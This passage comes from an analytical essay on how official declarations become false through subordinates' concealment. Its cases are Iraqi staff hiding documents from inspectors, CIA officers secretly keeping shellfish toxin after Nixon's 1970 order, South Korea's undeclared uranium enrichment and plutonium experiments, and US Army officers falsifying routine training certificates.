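The Iraqi government considered one more voluntary disclosure in early 2002, when the United States and Britain were accusing it of restarting its programmes. It would publish its old declarations in newspapers. In letters to each other, officials, scientists and intelligence agencies objected that publication would violate non-proliferation treaties, expose Iraq's former suppliers and give away details of its missiles. Braut-Hegghammer found nobody objecting that it would expose an active weapons programme. This is good evidence that these officials knew of none, because they had no foreign audience to impress.

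### Orders that staff did not believe

In November 2002 the Security Council found Iraq in breach of its obligations and demanded a new declaration and new inspections. Iraq responded in December with thousands of pages. Its officials had removed some information they had declared in earlier years, because they feared it would look like a violation.

The leadership also issued orders to cooperate. Officials at inspection sites were to let inspectors in even without an Iraqi escort, which was a real change from the 1990s. But Braut-Hegghammer found many cases where staff did not carry out such orders. Ministers spent hours pleading with people in their own departments to cooperate, and had to explain that the order was genuine and that ignoring it would lead to war. Amin, who had drawn up the report on Kamel's knowledge in 1995, spent hours pleading with his staff in early 2003, but only some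 of them increased their cooperation.

Some officials and scientists also hid valuable documents, including designs for centrifuges, which the inspectors were looking for. A few kept them in their gardens. According to Braut-Hegghammer, some hoped to make money from the papers, while others were waiting for the regime to fall, which they thought increasingly likely. Some of these people may have started by obeying orders, since Kamel had told officials in 1991 to hide the evidence, but they were disobeying once they kept the papers after the policy had changed.

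Fear was another motive. Pauly, summarising Braut-Hegghammer's research, says subordinates worried that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. The worry was sensible, because an official who obeyed an order that turned out to be a loyalty test might be imprisoned or killed, and even if the order was genuine, disclosing his one file would probably not have prevented the likely war. The government had also spent years telling inspectors one thing and its staff another, so an official told in 2003 to answer every question could reasonably wonder whether the order was meant for staff to follow or only for inspectors to hear.

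Braut-Hegghammer writes that after the inspectors left in 1998, some scientists proposed new weapons programmes, and officials told them not to proceed because this would violate UN resolutions. She also found several documents in which Saddam and other senior figures asked for confirmation that Iraq had no active programmes. She concedes that these requests could mean the leaders were interested in having such programmes, but thinks they were worried because they could not fully supervise their scientists. Her reading makes it more likely that Saddam meant it literally when he asked Huwaysh whether there were programmes he did not know about.

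Iraq was right in early 2003 that it had no chemical or biological weapons, but any claim that it had handed over all its documents would have been false. A minister could have made that claim sincerely, because he could not have checked every garden for hidden documents. Other omissions were deliberate. Iraq's leaders had kept the security services out of the declarations, and somebody had decided to cut information from the last one.

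It is hard to tell how common disobedience was. Braut-Hegghammer gives examples but no count, and some of her sources are the papers of men who were responsible for making cooperation work and would naturally prefer to blame their staff. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), however, says that Saddam's subordinates rarely varied how they carried out his wishes on strategic matters. But it also says that they often acted on what they took to be his implied orders, and cites limited evidence that he withdrew from the details of working with the UN after 1991. The two accounts are compatible, because Saddam could decide whether Iraq had a nerve gas programme but could not make sure a particular engineer gave up his drawings, especially if the engineer thought Saddam secretly wanted him to keep them.

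### Rival explanations

Pauly puts more of the blame on the United States. He argues that a threat works only if the target believes that it can avoid punishment by complying. He uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of giving this assurance while also making the threat convincing. Saddam doubted early on that he could avoid punishment. In a recording from August 1991, he told his advisers that changing your behaviour will not reduce the harm once an enemy has decided to hurt you. Pauly argues that the Iraqis made concessions mainly when they thought the other side already had the information, because a confession could then do little further damage. This fits well with Kamel's rule and the sudden openness after his defection.

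Pauly thinks that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, but they explain the leadership's behaviour in similar ways, since both say that confession brought Iraq no relief. They differ more over what would have happened if Washington had made a believable promise to lift the sanctions. Pauly's theory implies that Iraq would have disclosed much more. The disobedience of 2003 suggests that even with such a promise, ministers would have struggled to collect the papers, particularly from people who hoped to sell them. Still, Pauly's theory may explain some of the disobedience. By early 2003 even Amer al-Saadi, who presented Iraq's case to the world's press, was saying that war was coming. A scientist who agreed had little reason to give up documents that might be useful to him under the next government.

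Koblentz argues that Saddam was shielding the organisation that protected him from coups. This explanation fits the late 1990s best, because after Kamel's defection UNSCOM started to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons and asked to visit military facilities and Saddam's palaces. It also helps explain the gaps in the biological declarations, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the security services were a red line for the regime. But Koblentz's argument does not explain why officials kept quiet about a forgotten filament-winding machine, or why scientists kept centrifuge designs at home after the leadership had told everyone to cooperate.

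The theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran is better supported by what he said after his capture than by Iraqi records. According to the National Security Archive (2013), he told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. But Braut-Hegghammer recounts that he also insisted to his interrogators that Iraq had told the truth about having no weapons in the 1990s and that nobody had believed it. These statements can be reconciled if Saddam denied having the weapons and was glad that Iran did not believe him, but this would be a much weaker form of bluffing.

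The Iraq Survey Group accepted the theory that Saddam was bluffing, but its witnesses gave it only modest support. Al-Majid said Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak but had never revealed that he was deceiving the world. A former minister, Humam Abd al-Khaliq, said Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. Pauly found no new evidence for a bluff.

UN inspectors suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq was afraid to look disarmed in front of Iran. Investigators reached the same conclusion after the war, but Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of them were the same people, so the later conclusion was not fully independent of the earlier one.

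The theory that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might have a secret arsenal also fits poorly with what Iraq did in his last months in power. Al-Saadi and his colleagues proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Blix thought some of these would have worked within months. Iraqi officials also investigated the American and British allegations about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium imports, and sent their answers to the IAEA. Saddam would hardly have let them do this if he had still wanted to keep Iran guessing.

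## United States: the toxins the CIA kept after the president ordered them destroyed

In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the United States to destroy its stocks of toxins, poisons that living organisms make. Three men at the CIA kept about 11 grams of one toxin in a freezer in Washington, and the agency's leaders did not find out until 1975. The main source is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the transcript of three days of Senate hearings that Frank Church chaired in September 1975. The witnesses testified under oath, but they were recalling events more than five years old, and those who had been in charge at the time were defending their own conduct.

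### What Nixon ordered and who saw it in writing

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing ones. He wanted as much favourable publicity from the decision as possible, according to the National Security Archive. The formal text, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was marked Top Secret and went to seven officials, including CIA director Richard Helms.

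Toxins needed a separate decision because they come from living things but are not themselves alive, so people could argue over whether they were biological or chemical weapons. In *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger, asked for a study of them by mid-January 1970. Helms received a copy of the memorandum. On 14 February the White House announced that Nixon had ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and of all toxin stocks not needed for defensive research. The new policy applied whether a toxin came from a biological process or from chemical synthesis. A second secret memorandum followed on 20 February, and Helms was again among the addressees.

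Neither memorandum reached Nathan Gordon, the chemist who ran the CIA branch responsible for such poisons. He learned of the first decision from an editorial in The Washington Post and of the second from the newspapers, and then asked for copies of the press releases. Helms explained that the White House wanted the CIA to restrict secret documents tightly. He was sure he had passed the February memorandum to Thomas Karamessines, his deputy for covert operations, but doubted that it had gone further. Gordon therefore had to interpret a press release without the memorandum that would have shown him that the policy covered the CIA. Neither the committee nor the CIA could find any written order inside the agency to destroy toxins, or even to report whether it had any.

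### The offer from Fort Detrick

Since 1952 the CIA had paid an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop poisons and ways of delivering them, and to store a stock for possible CIA use. The project, code-named MKNAOMI, cost about $3 million over 18 years. Only two or three CIA officers were cleared for it at any time. The agency is known to have issued shellfish toxin for an operation only once, in 1960, when Gary Powers carried a poisoned pin on his spy flight over the Soviet Union so that he could kill himself if captured. But the project had also produced a pistol that fired poisoned darts almost silently, and William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, agreed that the toxin was for offensive use too.

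After the February announcement, Gordon discussed the stock with his division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, and drafted a memorandum for Karamessines to send to Helms. He summarised Nixon's orders, noted that the CIA's material did not appear on Fort Detrick's inventory and listed shellfish poison as part of the stock. He suggested that, if Helms wanted to "continue this special capability", the CIA could move everything to a private laboratory in Baltimore, which would store it for up to 75,000 dollars a year. According to Gordon, Gottlieb decided against sending the memorandum and closed the project instead. Only an unsigned carbon copy survives, and Helms and Karamessines testified that they had never seen the memorandum.

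Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and told the Army that it could do what it liked with the CIA's stock. Some days later, he said, somebody there telephoned to ask if he wanted the agency's five grams of shellfish toxin back before the Army destroyed the rest. He thought the caller was Charles Senseney, the Army's project officer. Gordon discussed the offer with his own project officer, David Boston, and a consultant, Alex Batlin, and they accepted. They did not tell Gottlieb or anyone else above them.

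Colby gave a different order of events, based on interviews his staff had conducted a few months earlier. In his version, the toxin had already arrived when Gordon's chief told him to have the Army destroy the CIA's material. Gordon passed on the instruction but left out the toxin he now had. If this is right, he knew he was carrying out the order incompletely. The CIA had not logged the delivery, so both versions rest on memory.

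Gordon expected five grams and got about 11, in two cans. One was labeled as the CIA's five grams, and the other as coming from a Public Health Service shellfish laboratory in Rhode Island. Inventories from February 1970 listed 5.2 grams for the CIA at Fort Detrick and 2.8 for the Army, so about three grams were on neither list. Colby could not explain the difference. People at Fort Detrick may well have used the transfer to save some of their own stock too.

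The storeroom also contained eight milligrams of cobra venom. TIME's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* says that Gordon moved this from Fort Detrick too, but in his testimony he described receiving only the shellfish toxin. TIME's *The Exotic Arsenal* lists eight other lethal substances and 27 that would temporarily incapacitate people. Colby thought that which of these the order covered was a technical question, but he did not dispute that keeping so much shellfish toxin violated it.

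### Why they kept it

In his defence, Gordon told the senators that he and his colleagues had regarded shellfish toxin as a chemical and had thought that Nixon's orders applied only to the Defense Department.

The first defence is very weak. The White House had addressed this exact point in the February announcement, and Gordon had included the toxin in his own draft memorandum. Under questioning, he admitted that he and his colleagues had "rethought the question" after the telephone call.

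The second argument, that the order did not cover the CIA, is somewhat better, because the announcement did refer to "military programs" and Nixon had asked only the Secretary of Defense for recommendations on disposal. Senator Robert Morgan thought the fault lay higher up and the committee was blaming the wrong man. But if Gordon had believed in February that the CIA was exempt, he would not have needed to offer Helms a way of keeping the stock. Helms himself said the order "certainly" applied to the agency.

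Sayre Stevens, who investigated the matter for Colby, had a simpler explanation. The people involved knew how hard it was to extract the toxin from shellfish, and "they simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Gordon gave a similar reason, citing the years of costly research behind it. The toxin was valuable enough that medical researchers asked Colby in 1975 to give it to them instead of destroying it, but nobody at the CIA did research with it in those five years. Gordon also wanted it available in case the agency needed it for an operation. Senator Walter Huddleston pointed out that this made little sense either, because the officials who would decide on such an operation did not know that the toxin existed.

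Gordon could have asked for permission. Another part of the Army apparently reported about three grams of shellfish toxin and got the National Security Council's approval to keep it for research. He could also have asked the CIA's lawyers what the order meant, but he testified that this had not occurred to him.

These men had far less reason to be afraid than an Iraqi officer did. When Colby testified, at least one of those who had disobeyed the order still worked at the agency, and Colby had not yet disciplined him. Hiding the toxins took only three technical specialists who agreed with one another and had a lockable room, whereas Soviet officials had used a large organisation to hide their programme.

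### What the director said he had ordered

Helms testified that he and Karamessines had agreed at once that they must comply. Helms gave the order orally, as he often did, and said that an agreement with two officers he had trusted for years was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". Karamessines said he had told Gottlieb to end the programme and send anything the CIA itself held to Fort Detrick to be destroyed. Gottlieb later reported that he had done so.

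Gordon swore that no order to destroy toxins had ever reached him, and said he would have been "a darned fool" not to search the storeroom if somebody had told him to. According to Colby, Gordon did receive an instruction, but it concerned the material at Fort Detrick. The order Karamessines remembered giving covered everything, but it may have become an order to close down a project by the time it reached Gordon. Helms believed that all the CIA's biological material was at Fort Detrick. But the storeroom already had half a gram of shellfish toxin before the transfer, which an order about Fort Detrick would have missed even if it had been fully obeyed.

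This account calls for caution because Gottlieb, the link between the two sides, was not among the witnesses at the hearings. Helms and Karamessines had an obvious interest in remembering a clear order, and no document confirms that they gave one. But Gordon had good reason to say that his superiors had approved, and instead he took the blame for himself and his two colleagues. Stevens found no sign of a private instruction to ignore the public order. Gottlieb, Karamessines and Helms most likely all believed that the toxins were gone.

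They sincerely believed that the toxins had been destroyed, but none of them had tried very hard to check, and nobody asked for a count or looked in the storeroom. Church asked Helms who had told him about the destruction. "I read about it in the newspapers," Helms said, "in addition to everything else."

Nixon may have known even less. Helms did not recall telling Nixon, Kissinger or the National Security Council's study group that the CIA had biological weapons, and said the agency would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group. He said Nixon might have heard about the project as vice president in the 1950s, but Helms did not know whether he had. The officials who drafted the policy therefore probably did not know about one of the stocks it covered.

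### How the toxin came to light

The discovery began in 1973, when James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, told employees to report any questionable activities. Colby repeated the instruction after he took over. For two years nobody reported the shellfish toxin, though at least one of the men who had kept it still worked at the agency. In late April 1975 somebody mentioned the link with Fort Detrick.

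Colby's statement is inconsistent about who gave the agency its first lead. In one passage he credits an officer with no direct part in the project, and in another he says that the retired branch chief, evidently Gordon, had "provided the initial lead". If the second version is right, the agency depended on the candour of the man who had kept the toxin.

Stevens then had to find the records, which were under an old code name that one officer happened to remember. In January 1973 the CIA had destroyed its files on drug research, and Colby could not rule out that some papers on the project were among them. The first people Stevens asked played down a 1963 report by the CIA's inspector general that described the poison programme. He did not think they were lying, but they talked about minor parts of the programme, and he admitted that this had made him slower to pursue the report.

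Stevens's search reached the storeroom, a vault of about 8 by 10 feet, on 20 May 1975. Nobody had inventoried it during Gordon's time there. According to the labels on the cans, nobody could use the contents without permission from "P600". No one Stevens spoke to at the CIA knew who or what P600 was.

Once Stevens asked the right questions, he encountered no attempt to hide anything. The CIA promptly told the White House and the chairmen of its oversight committees in Congress. Colby deserves credit for this, particularly because the discovery was certain to embarrass the CIA, which the Senate was already investigating.

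### Which American statements became untrue

The February 1970 announcement was true when the White House made it, because Nixon had ordered the destruction. The Army then destroyed its stocks in an elaborate, partly public procedure that Senator Charles Mathias said was meant to impress Americans and other nations. Anyone who took this as proof that the United States had kept toxins only for defensive research was mistaken.

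The nearest thing to a false certificate in the testimony is a secret report that a National Security Council committee sent to Nixon on 25 January 1973. Morgan read parts of it aloud. The committee told him that the disposal of biological weapons was "virtually complete" and that laboratories would keep small quantities of agents for defensive research. "Virtually" left some room for error, but the CIA's toxin was neither awaiting disposal nor in use for research, and the committee probably did not know about it. The senators who questioned Colby and Gordon cited no assurance to Congress that the discovery had proved false.

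Church said at the start of the hearings that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States had made a "solemn international commitment" against them. This is wrong if he meant the Biological Weapons Convention, which dates from 1972. In 1970 the United States had a publicly announced national policy, but no treaty required it.

The United States ratified the convention in 1975, and it took effect on 26 March that year. Article I forbids members to keep toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and Colby accepted that 11 grams was too much for research. But Article II gave members nine months to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful purposes, and the CIA found the toxin in the second month. The better reading is that the United States still had time to comply, though a strict lawyer might say that keeping the toxin was already a breach. If it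 had stayed in the freezer until the end of December, the United States would have broken the treaty without knowing it. No formal treaty declaration was false, because the yearly returns did not yet exist.

### A small amount, found in the end

The CIA's defenders can fairly call this a minor affair. Eleven grams is about two teaspoons of powder. The Army destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick, nobody used the toxin, and the agency found it and reported itself. Helms called the episode "an aberration". The toxin was a negligible military threat to other countries. A CIA official had told the committee that it could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it, but Gordon replied that killing large numbers with it would mean lining them up and inoculating them one at a time.

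Church had heard that the CIA's 11 grams was about a third of all the shellfish toxin anyone had ever produced. It was also far more than the agency needed for suicide pins or assassinations, the only uses it had seriously considered.

The system took more than five years to correct itself, and for the first three nobody was looking. The correction then depended on two directors who kept asking and on employees who still remembered the project. Gordon had retired in 1972, and a few more retirements might have left nobody at the agency who knew what was in the cans. If Nixon had asked Helms to certify that the agency had no such toxins, at any time from the spring of 1970 until Helms left the CIA in 1973, Helms would probably have signed in good faith. Colby was more cautious after the discovery. When Senator Gary Hart asked whether there could be poisons in other vaults, Colby answered that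 he could not be absolutely sure that no officer had hidden something somewhere.

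## South Korea: nuclear experiments the government said it did not know about

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium four years earlier without the government's knowledge. Like the men who kept the CIA's toxin, the scientists had hidden a very small amount of forbidden material in a government laboratory. But South Korea had been under IAEA safeguards since 1975, so the scientists' secrecy made the country's formal declarations false.

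In November 2004, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei described the case to the agency's Board of Governors in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*. His inspectors had made three trips to South Korea, where they took samples, examined records and interviewed some of the scientists. Their findings about the material are fairly solid, but ElBaradei mostly repeated what South Korea had told him about who had known of the work.

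### The undeclared work

The scientists worked for the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, and enrichment raises that share. KAERI turned uranium metal into vapour and used finely tuned lasers to separate out the uranium-235 atoms. It had developed the lasers for other elements. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004) say in *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* that they were originally meant to separate a form of gadolinium that absorbs neutrons.

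In early 2000 the scientists fed 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal into the process and obtained about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 per cent, with a peak of 77 per cent. They had been preparing since 1993 by testing how uranium evaporates and absorbs light.

The metal came from a stock of about 154 kilograms that KAERI had made in the 1980s without reporting it. Inspectors found 133 kilograms remaining but could not confirm how much KAERI had made, because it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

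The plutonium work was older. In 1981 scientists put 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium into a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days, which turned a little of it into plutonium. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the fuel and tried to extract the plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* gives the amount separated as 0.7 grams, but that was how much had formed in the fuel. South Korea thought less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution the scientists kept for analysis. KAERI had also tried to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981, but barely raised the enrichment above the natural level.

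None of this was nearly enough for a bomb, which takes 15 to 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or seven to ten kilograms of plutonium, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The enriched uranium weighed about 1/75,000 of the lower uranium figure, and most of it was not nearly enriched enough for a weapon. All the plutonium in the fuel came to 1/10,000 of the lower plutonium figure. Even if KAERI had extracted all the uranium-235 from its 154 kilograms of metal, it would have had only about 1.1 kilograms.

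The peak enrichment of 77 per cent is more worrying than the quantities, because bomb cores usually start at 80 to 90 per cent. Cheon's *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy* quotes the analyst Mark Gorwitz, who argued that once a country has mastered the physics, producing more is a matter of engineering. Kang and colleagues reply that a weapons programme would have needed much larger equipment than KAERI had. Both seem right. South Korea was a long way from a bomb, but its scientists had learned something useful for making one.

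### What South Korea had told the inspectors

Several of South Korea's earlier statements to the IAEA were therefore wrong or incomplete:

| Date | South Korea's statement | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | The uranium fuel was still in the Seoul reactor | Scientists had taken it out and dissolved it |
| September 1983 | KAERI had discarded an unirradiated fuel assembly | The assembly had spent 82 days in the reactor |
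| December 1999 | No acknowledgement of any plutonium separation | Scientists had attempted it in 1982 |
| March 2004 | Laser enrichment research used no nuclear material | Scientists had enriched uranium in 2000 |
| August 2004 | A new, wider declaration, including the laser work | It left out some of the metal production and the chemical experiment |

South Korea had also failed to report the uranium metal and the design of the laser enrichment facilities. Its 1983 statement contradicted its own report to the IAEA that the fuel had been in a reactor. Anyone who compared the two could have spotted the problem 20 years earlier.

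### How the experiments came out

The Additional Protocol forced the disclosure of the laser experiments. South Korea signed it in June 1999, about seven months before the scientists enriched the uranium, but it took effect only on 19 February 2004. The government then had 180 days to submit a much fuller declaration, and inspectors could ask to take samples in more places. Kang and colleagues report that KAERI realised it could hardly keep the experiments secret any longer and confessed to the science ministry in late June. Cheon writes that the ministry told the public on 2 September, after an American newsletter had published part of the ministry's confidential report to the IAEA.

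Inspectors discovered the plutonium experiment mainly through older methods. In November 1997 they found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul laboratory. The IAEA was still new to this kind of sampling and treated the result with caution. South Korea admitted nothing when the agency raised the matter in 1999. In October 2003 more samples confirmed the finding, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004.

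Kang and colleagues point out that KAERI had allowed the sampling although it had no duty to. The managers who agreed may not have known about an experiment 15 years earlier, or may have assumed that wiping a wall for a sample could not reveal it.

Even the declaration of August 2004 needed correcting. Inspectors discovered part of the metal production during their visits, and South Korea admitted the chemical experiment in October only because the IAEA had found public information and asked about it. The ministry was not necessarily still hiding things, since it depended on KAERI for its facts and KAERI had closed some of these laboratories long before.

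### Did the scientists act alone?

The science ministry said a small group of scientists had acted on their own initiative, Fox News reported. Cho Chang Beom, the ambassador to the IAEA, told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*) that ambitious scientists "went a little bit further without any authorization of the government". The Japan Times (2004) quoted Oh Joon, a Foreign Ministry official, as calling the enrichment an "isolated scientific experiment".

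This account made the affair sound smaller than it was. South Korea itself told the IAEA that about 14 scientists had taken part in at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea’s Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004) reports that KAERI's president, Chang In Soon, had personally authorised the enrichment. So the government's claim that it did not know can only mean that nobody above the head of a government institute knew.

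Chang was an unreliable source for his superiors. Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* reports that he told The Washington Post on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much beyond the 10 per cent average. Yet the government had reported the 77 per cent peak to the IAEA two weeks earlier. Chang was either misleading the public or unaware of the main result of an experiment he had approved.

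A diplomat in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that higher officials had probably known too, citing the number of scientists, the expensive equipment and South Korea's past efforts to deceive the agency. The equipment is weaker evidence than it seems. ElBaradei did not say who paid for the experiments. The money was presumably public, since KAERI was a state institute, but a ministry could have funded lasers for work on gadolinium without knowing that KAERI would also use them on uranium. The uranium metal was already in storage, so the forbidden part of the work would have added little to the cost.

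The past deception is harder to explain away. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and still maintained that the laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material. A South Korean embassy official told Kerr that the country had no obligation to accept such visits before the protocol took effect. This was a fair legal point, and a government can have innocent reasons to keep foreigners away from advanced lasers.

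The officials who passed on the denial may well have believed KAERI. But two requests to see the same laboratory should have made somebody at the ministry ask KAERI what the inspectors expected to find. If an official asked and KAERI lied, the government was deceived, but if nobody asked, the government's ignorance was closer to deliberate. ElBaradei's report does not show which happened.

KAERI's scientists had a motive to hide the work from their own government. Jungmin Kang told the Los Angeles Times that many of them wanted to experiment with enrichment and plutonium but needed American approval, which they resented because Japan faced looser rules. A minister who heard about the plan would have had to stop it or risk a quarrel with Washington. The newspaper also interviewed Daniel Pinkston, an American specialist, who thought that South Korea "clearly" wanted to hedge its bets. He may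 be right about some of the scientists, but he offered no evidence that a minister had decided to do so.

The government's claim that it did not know about the laser experiments is plausible, at least for ministers. Iraq had falsely blamed its scientists in 1991, but South Korea named the institute head who approved the experiments and let inspectors interview the people involved. The ministry also reported the work within two months of KAERI's confession, which is consistent with the claim.

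### The plutonium is a different matter

The same explanation is much less convincing for 1982. South Korea had started a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 under President Park Chung-hee and formally ended it in late 1976 under American pressure, as Kerr describes. An attempt to extract plutonium less than six years later might have been left over from that programme, or scientists who had worked on it might have made the attempt out of curiosity.

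The scientists also could not have hidden all of the work. They irradiated the fuel in a reactor under safeguards, and South Korea reported its transfer there to the IAEA. Somebody then had to account for fuel that no longer existed, which led to the two false reports of 1982 and 1983. KAERI may have supplied the wrong entries, and the national authority may have forwarded them without checking. ElBaradei did not say who was responsible.

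The science ministry weakened its own case. According to a Korean newspaper that Kerr cites, it said the government had reported the experiments to the IAEA in 1983, but with an error that caused confusion. If the government had knowingly reported them, it could not also claim that it did not know about them. The ministry might have meant only that it had passed on a form from KAERI, but then the form would not be evidence that the government had been open.

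Kang and colleagues accept that the ministry probably did not know until 2003, but they say that insiders knew about the plutonium work and that rumours of it had circulated among American intelligence officials since the early 1980s. It would be a little surprising if the Americans had heard the rumours and nobody in the South Korean government had.

The embassy official said that the government had no records of the experiment and that the relevant scientists had died or gone abroad. South Korea nevertheless assured the IAEA that the experiment had served only "the scientific interest of the scientists involved", which the government could hardly know without records or witnesses. Ministers in 2004 could sincerely say that they had never heard of the plutonium, but they could not vouch for what their predecessors had known in 1982.

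### Did South Korea get off lightly?

South Korea lobbied hard to keep the case from going to the UN Security Council, and succeeded. On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a statement by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada (IAEA 2004). The Board called the failure to report "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments were continuing, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It made no formal finding of non-compliance, which would have obliged it to report the case to the Security Council.

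Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that this was a mistake. In his view, a state that uses undeclared nuclear material over many years is clearly in non-compliance, particularly if it takes steps that look like concealment. He thinks politics played a dominant part in the decision. South Korea was participating in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet ruled against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. He also suspects that the decision influenced the Board a few months later, when it declined to refer Egypt.

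The journalist Gareth Porter goes further in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), pointing out that Iran had used 8 kilograms of uranium in similar laser experiments, against South Korea's 3.5, but that only South Korea had enriched it to near bomb grade. He also accuses ElBaradei of showing no curiosity about who had authorised the work, which is unfair because ElBaradei wrote that the agency would investigate further. Porter's comparison with Iran is selective, because the laser experiments were only part of Iran's undeclared work, and it is less persuasive now that Iran has enriched uranium far beyond what power reactors need.

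But Porter is right that Washington's position was political. Diplomats told Reuters before the meeting that the United States wanted to refer South Korea as a precedent for Iran. Iran then agreed with European governments to suspend enrichment, which removed any immediate chance of referring Iran. According to Porter, Colin Powell told the South Koreans that America would accept their explanation. At the Board meeting, the American delegate said his country "welcomes and applauds" South Korea's corrective actions. China Daily (2004) reported one non-aligned diplomat's complaint that "Allies of the U.S. can do what they want."

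There were reasonable arguments for leniency. South Korea had stopped the work, admitted the enrichment before inspectors could prove it, and given them access to people and places. It also tightened its controls on nuclear material and arranged special training for its scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Other states were about to make their own first declarations under the protocol, and a harsh response might have led them to leave out old secrets.

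Goldschmidt answers this well by pointing to Libya. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. Libya had run an actual weapons programme, yet the report led to no sanctions. The Board could have treated South Korea the same way. That would have embarrassed Seoul, but it would have recorded the violation without punishing the confession. Goldschmidt agrees that South Korea differed from Iran in important ways, since there was no sign of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment.

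The IAEA closed the case in June 2008. In its safeguards statement for 2007, it said it had clarified all the issues about South Korea's past undeclared activities. It had found no sign that the country had diverted declared material or still had undeclared material or activities, and it concluded that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. Goldschmidt notes that the agency explained the basis for this conclusion in an unpublished appendix. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what, if anything, the inspectors learned about who above Chang had known.

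## Routine certificates in the US armed forces: training records and financial audits

American officers have signed false statements about whether their soldiers took an online course. Unlike the false statements in the earlier cases, these did not protect hidden weapons or research, and the signers had little to gain from them. These statements are therefore a good guide to how reliable official signatures are in routine matters.

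The best-known account is *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) by Wong and Gerras, two retired Army officers who taught at the US Army War College. They examined what happens when the Army orders more than its units can do and then asks for written confirmation that everything was done. They talked with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff, and former commanders of battalions and brigades.

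Wong and Gerras report no random sample and no count of who admitted what, so their claim that Army officers routinely lie goes somewhat further than their evidence. The discussions tended to open with denials, and one captain insisted that he had never knowingly given a false report. After about 20 minutes, officers would start to hint at false reports and then give examples. They had nothing to gain by describing their own misconduct in detail, which weakens the objection that the interviewers kept pushing until they heard what they expected.

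### What officers signed for

One captain said a nine-man squad completed a 15-minute online course by having its smartest member take it nine times and print nine certificates. Another captain, newly in charge of a platoon, walked in on his sergeant printing certificates in other people's names.

Army rules also require a superior to counsel each officer within 30 days of the start of a rating period and every quarter after that. Three people must sign to confirm the counseling. Wong and Gerras say that the quarterly sessions very rarely happen and that officers make up the dates, taking care that none falls on a weekend.

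Some false reports concerned equipment and war. A captain reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, though he knew they would break down if they had to move. A colonel in Iraq had to inspect 150 polling sites. He said nobody could have done it, but he filled in the spreadsheet anyway. American commanders tended to give the foreign units they worked with low readiness ratings when their own unit arrived and higher ones when it was about to leave. One captain falsified a medical report by changing how far a soldier had stood from a bomb, because the accurate figure might have forced the evacuation of a lieutenant the unit needed.

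The officers rarely called any of this lying. They spoke of "checking the box", "fudging", "massaging" and "pencil-whipping", or said that they had set priorities and accepted prudent risk. Wong and Gerras attribute this to "ethical fading", a term from psychology for when people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. Repetition contributes to it, since an officer who signs for dozens of trivial things stops thinking of his signature as his word. Distance does too, since most officers would be very uncomfortable telling a superior to his face that they had done training they had skipped, but would find it easier to tick a box.

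Many of the officers also thought they lied only about things that did not matter. They said they reported casualties and enemy contact accurately and on time, and saved what one of them called "equivocation" for "dumb things". But they disagreed about which things were dumb. Some saw no harm in failing to report a gun that had gone off by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

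### The training arithmetic

Wong and Gerras rely on an earlier calculation of how much training the Army demanded of a company, the unit that a captain usually commands. *Stifled Innovation?* (Wong 2002) gives the calculation in enough detail to check.

He subtracts 109 days from the year for weekends, holidays, payday activities and the Christmas period, which leaves 256 days for training. According to his notes, he let companies train on 8 of the 52 weekends and on half the paydays, and took off only five days for Christmas. The 109 days would then be 88 weekend days, 10 federal holidays, 6 monthly paydays and 5 days at Christmas. The 256 figure is generous because it ignores the Army's four-day weekends. The Army's goal was 242 training days.

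To calculate how much time the required training would take, Wong and a group of officers studying at the War College collected every training order that a company received from the levels above it, and found more than 100 separate requirements. They estimated how long each would take, partly by asking a panel of former battalion commanders. The total was 297 ten-hour days, of which 254 were for the unit's combat mission and 43 for everything else, such as classes on sexual harassment or health benefits.

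| Assumption | Days required | Days available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's estimate | 297 | 256 | 41 days short |
| The Army's goal for training days | 297 | 242 | 55 days short |
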